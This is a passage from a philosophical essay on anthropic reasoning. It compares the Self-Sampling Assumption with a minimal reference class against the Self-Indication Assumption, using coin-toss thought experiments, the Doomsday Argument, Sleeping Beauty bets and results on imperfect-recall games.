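Whatever $b$ is, the two answers are practically the same. Bostrom could get different answers by using a different reference class for each toss, but Carlsmith doubts that he would want to, since the cases are so alike.

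### Is there a principled difference?

Bostrom tentatively suggests that you should follow the rule you expect to be right for the largest fraction of the observer-moments that apply it, which might justify treating some cases differently. The white-bearded people in Blackbeards and Whitebeards don't know which theory is true, so they face the same problem as you and are arguably applying the same rule. Someone whose evidence settles the question isn't applying any interesting rule, so you can leave them out. Bostrom acknowledges that it is hard to say when two people are following the same rule.

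The idea doesn't distinguish between Carlsmith's two tosses. Blue jackets exist only on tails, so in both tosses everyone in blue knows how the coin landed. Leaving them out of your reference class gives heads a probability of 1/2 both times. But if just one of the million people in the fixed-number toss also got a blue jacket on heads, the people in blue would no longer be certain how the coin landed. They would then belong in your class, and your probability for heads would rise from 1/2 to 0.999999.

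The tosses do differ in that the number of people depends on the coin in only one of them. Bostrom observes that the paradoxes of SSA arise in cases where the total varies, so a defender might use a narrow class for those and a wide one when the total is fixed. But this breaks down when you compare several possibilities at once. Suppose that God picks one of three worlds at random:

- World A has one person, in red.
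- World B has one person in red and 999,999 in blue.
- World C has a million people, all in red.

You see that you are wearing red. The reasoning Bostrom wants for the extra-people toss makes A and B equally likely, and the reasoning he needs for the fixed-number toss makes C about a million times as likely as B, so C is about a million times as likely as A. But everyone in A and C wears red and has the same evidence, so SSA makes those two worlds equally likely whichever reference class you use. SIA does favor C by a factor of a million, but that is the same preference for populous worlds that Bostrom rejects in the Presumptuous Philosopher.

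A defender can reply that the real cases are less alike than the tosses. Astronomers who read 3.1 K have minds like ours, and our remote descendants may not, so a single class could include the astronomers but exclude the descendants. This seems right, so Carlsmith's tosses don't refute using a class like ℜe to block the Doomsday Argument if future minds are radically different from ours. But the reply doesn't help if future people are like us.

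Bostrom answers the charge of arbitrariness by comparing reference classes with Bayesian priors, the probabilities you start from before taking the evidence into account. Someone with a strange enough prior could examine all the evidence and still deny that the Moon is smaller than the Earth. But every reasonable prior leads to the same answer, so we don't treat the Moon's size as a matter of opinion. Similarly, Bostrom thinks reasonable people can have different reference classes and still agree that they aren't freak observers, while disagreeing about the Doomsday Argument.

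Carlsmith agrees that the comparison with priors makes reference classes more respectable, but thinks that needing a second subjective ingredient is a serious disadvantage when nobody can explain what it represents. Neal rejects the comparison because a reference class, unlike a prior, doesn't express beliefs about the world. Even if the comparison holds, it only justifies different people using different reference classes. But someone weighing A, B and C together has to use one prior for all three, and no single reference class gives both answers that Bostrom wants.

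## The cost for learning and betting

The minimal class also causes problems for learning. In a case described by Carlsmith, God tosses a coin and creates ten people in white rooms whichever way it lands. If it lands heads, one person gets a red jacket and nine get blue ones, and if it lands tails, all ten get red. Suppose the rooms are dark at first and the ten people are exactly alike apart from their jackets.

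In the dark all ten have the same evidence, so your minimal class contains all of them and heads has probability 1/2. You can also work out what a red jacket would tell you about the coin:

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{red}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac1{10}}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac1{10} + \tfrac12 \times 1} = \frac1{11}$$

The light goes on and your jacket is red. Your probability for heads should now be 1/11, by conditionalization. SIA gives this answer, and so does SSA if the reference class still contains all ten people. SSA with the minimal class gives 1/2, because the class has shrunk to the people who see a red jacket, and at least one such person exists however the coin landed.

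If you had seen blue, you would have been certain of heads. So while you are in the dark, you know that your probability for heads will either stay at 1/2 or rise to 1. The chance of seeing red is 11/20, so on average you expect to end up at

$$\tfrac{11}{20} \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac{9}{20} \times 1 = 0.725$$

It is hard to see why you should be at 0.5 now if you expect the evidence to take you to 0.725.

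A case that Carlsmith adapts from Stuart Armstrong raises the same problem without anyone looking at a jacket. Ten people sit in the dark, one in a red jacket and nine in blue. After an hour, God kills the nine in blue if a fair coin landed heads, or the one in red if it landed tails, and then rings a bell. You had an even chance of surviving whatever colour your jacket was, so hearing the bell gives you no evidence about the colour. Your probability of wearing red should therefore stay at 1/10. With the minimal class it rises to 1/2, since the survivors wear red if the coin landed heads and blue if it landed tails.

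As in Blackbeards and Whitebeards, the trouble arises only because the people are otherwise exact copies. If the ten people in the first case had different memories, the minimal class would give very nearly 1/11.

### Information lost when the light goes on

Bostrom rejects the minimal class, but in *Observation Selection Theory* he defends letting the reference class change as you learn, and a supporter of the minimal class could use the same defence. In Incubator, a man sits in the dark and then sees that his beard is black. He has gained a fact but also lost one, since he can no longer truly think "I am now ignorant of my beard colour". The words "this observer-moment has a black beard" also now refer to a different moment. His new evidence is therefore not just his old evidence plus one more fact, and Bostrom concludes that the man may adopt a new reference class, though he doesn't claim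 that rationality requires it.

Carlsmith replies that we lose information of this kind all the time. When a clock moves from 7:00 to 7:01, you lose the information that it is 7:00, and nobody thinks this is a reason to stop conditionalizing. Bostrom could answer that the loss matters only when it changes your reference class, but whether the class should change is what is in dispute. Your ignorance a moment ago also had no bearing on the coin.

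Carlsmith lists three writers whose rules keep the probability of heads at 1/2 before and after you see red: Neal (if the people are exact copies), the philosopher Christopher Meacham and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Under the rule Halpern defends in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (2018), you assign probabilities to complete histories and rule out those in which you are never in your present state of information. Halpern proves that if you never forget anything, your probabilities for histories then change by conditionalization. You condition on the fact that this state occurs at some time, but not on the fact that you are in it now.

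This is a respectable defence for someone who has lost track of time, the situation Halpern has in mind. It doesn't carry over easily to the jackets, because all ten people could know what time it is. Halpern's model also treats different people as separate agents. Any one of the ten sees red in a tenth of the heads histories and all of the tails histories, so the model gives 1/11. Getting 1/2 requires treating them like ten moments in one person's life. SSA treats uncertainty about who you are like uncertainty about what time it is, but Halpern's arguments about time don't show that this is right.

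### "I have a red jacket" or "someone has"

Anthony DiGiovanni begins *Is God's coin toss with equal numbers a counterexample to mrcSSA?* by arguing that the minimal class gives the right answer in the jackets case after all. (The abbreviation stands for SSA with the minimal reference class.) Given that you are in one of the rooms, your chance of having a red jacket is 1/10 on heads and 1 on tails, just as it would be for someone you were watching from outside. The choice of reference class affects only the probability that you are in one of the rooms at all. Before you see your jacket, the minimal class contains everyone in the rooms, so that probability is 1 on either result. Once you see that your jacket is red, the probability of heads is therefore 1/11.

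DiGiovanni then withdraws the argument, crediting Jesse Clifton with the correction. The calculation uses "I have a red jacket" as your evidence. But under the minimal class, the evidence that bears on the coin is only "someone has a red jacket", which is certain however the coin lands.

The original calculation still suggests amending the rule so that you use the minimal class while you are ignorant and conditionalize from then on. This solves the jacket problem, but it can bring back the doomsday shift. Suppose everyone who ever lives spends an hour not knowing their birth rank, with nothing else to tell them apart. During that hour your minimal class contains all of them, and early doom in Carlsmith's example has a probability of 10%. You then learn that your rank is about 60 billion, and conditionalizing raises the probability to 99%, as in the Doomsday Argument. The unamended rule leaves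 it at 10% because your class changes when you learn your rank, and the same kind of change made the rule ignore the jacket.

Real people have never been in this position, so they could follow the amended rule without any doomsday shift. Learning that there were 100 billion births before yours instead of 60 billion wouldn't cause a shift either, because people in the distant future never shared your uncertainty between those two figures. But the rule would make your beliefs depend on the order you learned things. Someone who spent a minute in the dark would give heads a probability of 1/11, while someone who woke with the lights on would give it 1/2, even though both know the same things about the coin and the jackets.

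You could avoid this by reasoning as if everyone had started out ignorant. But then you need to decide who counts as "everyone", which is the old problem of choosing a reference class. If you include later generations, the Doomsday Argument's shift toward early extinction returns.

### Adam learns that he is first

Matthew Adelstein argues in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024) that everyone who rejects SIA has to accept the Doomsday Argument. In his example, Adam is the only person alive but doesn't know that he is the first human, or even what year it is. He thinks it equally likely that the first human has no descendants and that the first human has enough to bring the total number of people to 10 billion. If there are 10 billion people, he has only a one in 10 billion chance of being the first. When a voice from heaven tells him that he is the first, he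 should become almost certain that he will have no descendants.

Adelstein adds that God will create Eve, and through her billions of people, unless twenty coins all land heads. If only the coins decide whether Adam has descendants, the prior chance that he has none is about one in a million. Learning that he is first multiplies the odds of twenty heads by 10 billion, so Adam should expect twenty heads at odds of about 9,500 to 1. Adelstein finds this absurd. Under SIA, Adam would have started out favouring the larger population by a factor of 10 billion, and learning that he is first would only have cancelled this.

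A defender of the minimal class can deny that Adam should conditionalize when he hears the voice, because hearing it changes his reference class from everyone who doesn't know their rank to everyone who knows they are first. One such person exists on either hypothesis, so his probability for twenty heads stays at one in a million.

This reply assumes that all the ignorant people had identical evidence. If their memories differed, the defender would instead deny the earlier premise that someone who rejects SIA has no reason to favour the larger population. With varied memories, the minimal class favours larger populations almost as strongly as SIA does, so the voice would only return Adam to his original credences.

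Adelstein anticipates the refusal to conditionalize, and cites the philosopher David Builes for a similar view. If learning that you are early never lowers your confidence in a large population, while learning that you are late proves there is one, your confidence can only go up. Adelstein compares this to "heads I win, tails we're even". The same fault gave an expected probability of 0.725 in the jackets example.

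The strange prediction about the coins doesn't entirely disappear either. If Adam knows about the coins but not his rank, he believes that they will probably all land heads if he is the first human. He gives up this belief as soon as he learns that he is. The minimal class gives him sensible expectations after the voice speaks, but they don't fit with what he believed before.

### Sleeping Beauty's bets

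Bets can show whether this kind of mismatch does practical harm. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, wake her on Monday, and later that day tell her it is Monday. That night they toss a fair coin, and if it lands tails they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this in advance.

When she wakes, her minimal class contains one awakening on heads and two on tails, so heads has probability 1/2. The other half is divided equally between Monday and Tuesday. Conditional on its being Monday, heads therefore has probability

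$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/4} = \frac23$$

But once she hears that it is Monday, her class contains one moment on either result, and the probability of heads is 1/2 again.

| Probability of heads | On waking | On waking, conditional on Monday | After hearing it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal class | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Conditionalizing from 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The final answer of 1/2 is attractive because nobody has tossed the coin yet, and 2/3 would be a small doomsday shift. The minimal class also makes people outside the experiment irrelevant. Bostrom shows in *Observation Selection Theory Applied* that with the universal class, the answer on waking is 2/5 if Beauty is the only person who ever exists and approaches 1/3 as the number of outsiders grows.

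Halpern defends the change from 2/3 to 1/2 by distinguishing the probability of heads given that it is Monday from the probability after *learning* that it is Monday. The two can differ. For example, you might think that if your spouse were unfaithful you would never find out, but you would no longer think so after finding out. However, that example works because finding out is a surprise. Beauty knew that she would hear the day if it was Monday, so hearing it tells her nothing beyond the fact that it is Monday. Halpern's case must therefore rest on her not having known the time.

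Halpern also discusses a set of bets devised by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. On Sunday Beauty pays $15 for a ticket worth $30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, she pays $10 for a ticket worth $20 if it lands heads. Each bet looks fair to someone who gives heads a probability of 1/2. On heads she loses $15 and gains $10. On tails she gains $15 but loses $10 twice. She ends up $5 poorer either way, and the bookmaker can arrange this without knowing anything she doesn't.

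Halpern replies with bets that also guarantee a loss for someone who gives heads a probability of 1/3 on waking. On Sunday she pays $15 for a ticket worth $30 on heads. On waking she pays $20 for a ticket worth $30 on tails, and if she wakes twice, the bookmaker counts the purchase only once. She loses $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. The result depends on how many times the bookmaker counts a repeated bet, so neither set of bets settles what Beauty should believe.

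It also depends on how Beauty makes decisions. Under causal decision theory, you judge an act by its effects. Under evidential decision theory, you judge it by how good the news would be that you were going to do it. When Beauty uses evidential decision theory to consider Hitchcock's waking bet, her accepting it is evidence that on tails she accepts it twice. She then has equal chances of winning $10 and losing $20, so she refuses, and the bookmaker's scheme fails. Carlsmith notes that if she combined evidential decision theory with SIA's 1/3, she would count the second awakening twice. She would demand winnings of $40 on heads to risk $10 per waking on tails, when $20 would break even.

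Several researchers, including the philosopher R. A. Briggs and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, have worked on which decision theory goes with which answer. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study a general version of the minimal class's answer, called generalized double halving. For any complete path through a game that passes through your present state of information,

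$$P(\text{path} \mid \text{your information}) = \frac{P(\text{path})}{P(\text{you reach this information at least once})}$$

and other paths have probability zero. This is the formula for the minimal class, with paths in place of worlds.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that someone who combines this rule with evidential decision theory never has a reason to abandon a plan partway through if it was the best one to adopt before the game started. What you do in a state of information can't change whether you reach that state, so the denominator is the same for every option. Your choice also doesn't affect paths that miss the state. The option that looks best when you get there is therefore the one that most improves the whole plan, with the rest of the plan held fixed.

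That proviso matters because you can get stuck with a plan that you could improve only by changing two choices at once. In one of their games, the player chooses between left, centre and right, and may face the same choice again without knowing which time it is. Left, then right, then X pays 5, right followed by Y pays 1, and everything else pays nothing. Someone who plans on right and Y gets 1 and can't do better by changing either choice alone. Tossing a coin between left and right each time and then choosing X would pay 1.25 on average.

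Combining SIA-style probabilities with causal decision theory also allows the best plan, but it allows additional bad ones. In the same game, someone who combines them can stay with centre and X, which yields nothing. So in games like this, the minimal class with evidential decision theory does at least as well.

These results assume a single player with a single payoff, which suits Beauty because all her awakenings share a bank account. The people in jackets may not share one. Suppose each of them, before seeing their jacket's color, pays $11 for a ticket worth $20 if the jacket is red. Each also pays $100 for a ticket worth $110 on tails, refunded if the jacket is blue. Both prices are fair given their probabilities at that point. Anyone who then sees red assigns tails a probability of only 1/2 under the minimal class and will sell the second ticket for $55, for a total loss of $36. Anyone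 who sees blue loses the $11 paid for the first ticket.

Evidential decision theory doesn't help people who care only about their own money, but it does help if they pool their winnings. A person in red then reasons that if the coin landed tails, all ten of them are selling, so they should demand at least $100. Someone who had learned from the jacket and gave tails a probability of 10/11 would demand the same. Pooling changes only how they bet, and they still think heads and tails equally likely. Carlsmith therefore separates how to bet from what to believe, since we also want to know what kind of world we live in when no bet is on offer.

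### Counting copies across worlds

Carlsmith's own answer to the jackets case is to consider only your epistemic copies, as the minimal class does, but to count them, as SIA does. In the dark, ten people share your evidence whether the coin lands heads or tails, so SIA gives heads 1/2. After you see that your jacket is red, one person shares your evidence on heads and ten on tails, so SIA favours tails by 10 to 1 without needing a wider reference class. It also leaves your credence at 1/10 after the bell.

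But it has its own trouble with learning. Beauty gives heads 1/2 on Sunday and 1/3 on Monday morning, even though she knew all along that she would wake. In Halpern's more extreme version, the coin has a 99% chance of landing heads, and Beauty wakes 9,900 times if it lands tails. She goes to sleep 99% sure of heads and wakes up 99% sure of tails. Carlsmith answers that this particular waking moment might never have existed, so its existence is evidence for the result that produces more such moments. Anyone convinced by this will find it hard to resist the Presumptuous Philosopher, who reasons the same way about whole universes.

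Carlsmith admits that SIA can also make outlandish theories hard to dismiss, such as the theory that an advanced civilization does nothing but simulate your current experience over and over. However improbable you find this, someone can propose a version with enough copies of you to outweigh your doubts. Taken to its limit, SIA probably makes you certain that the universe contains infinitely many people with your evidence.

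SIA also has difficulty comparing one infinite universe with another. Suppose God flips a fair coin and creates an endless line of people, giving red jackets to one in every million if it lands heads and to everyone if it lands tails. You see that your jacket is red. Infinitely many people are in your situation either way, so SIA gives no answer unless you add a further rule, such as comparing how densely they are spaced. SSA with a wider class has a similar problem, because it has to divide one infinite number by another. With the minimal class, you in effect consider only whether at least one copy of you exists. That does give an answer, but the probability of tails stays at 1/2, as it was before you looked at your jacket.
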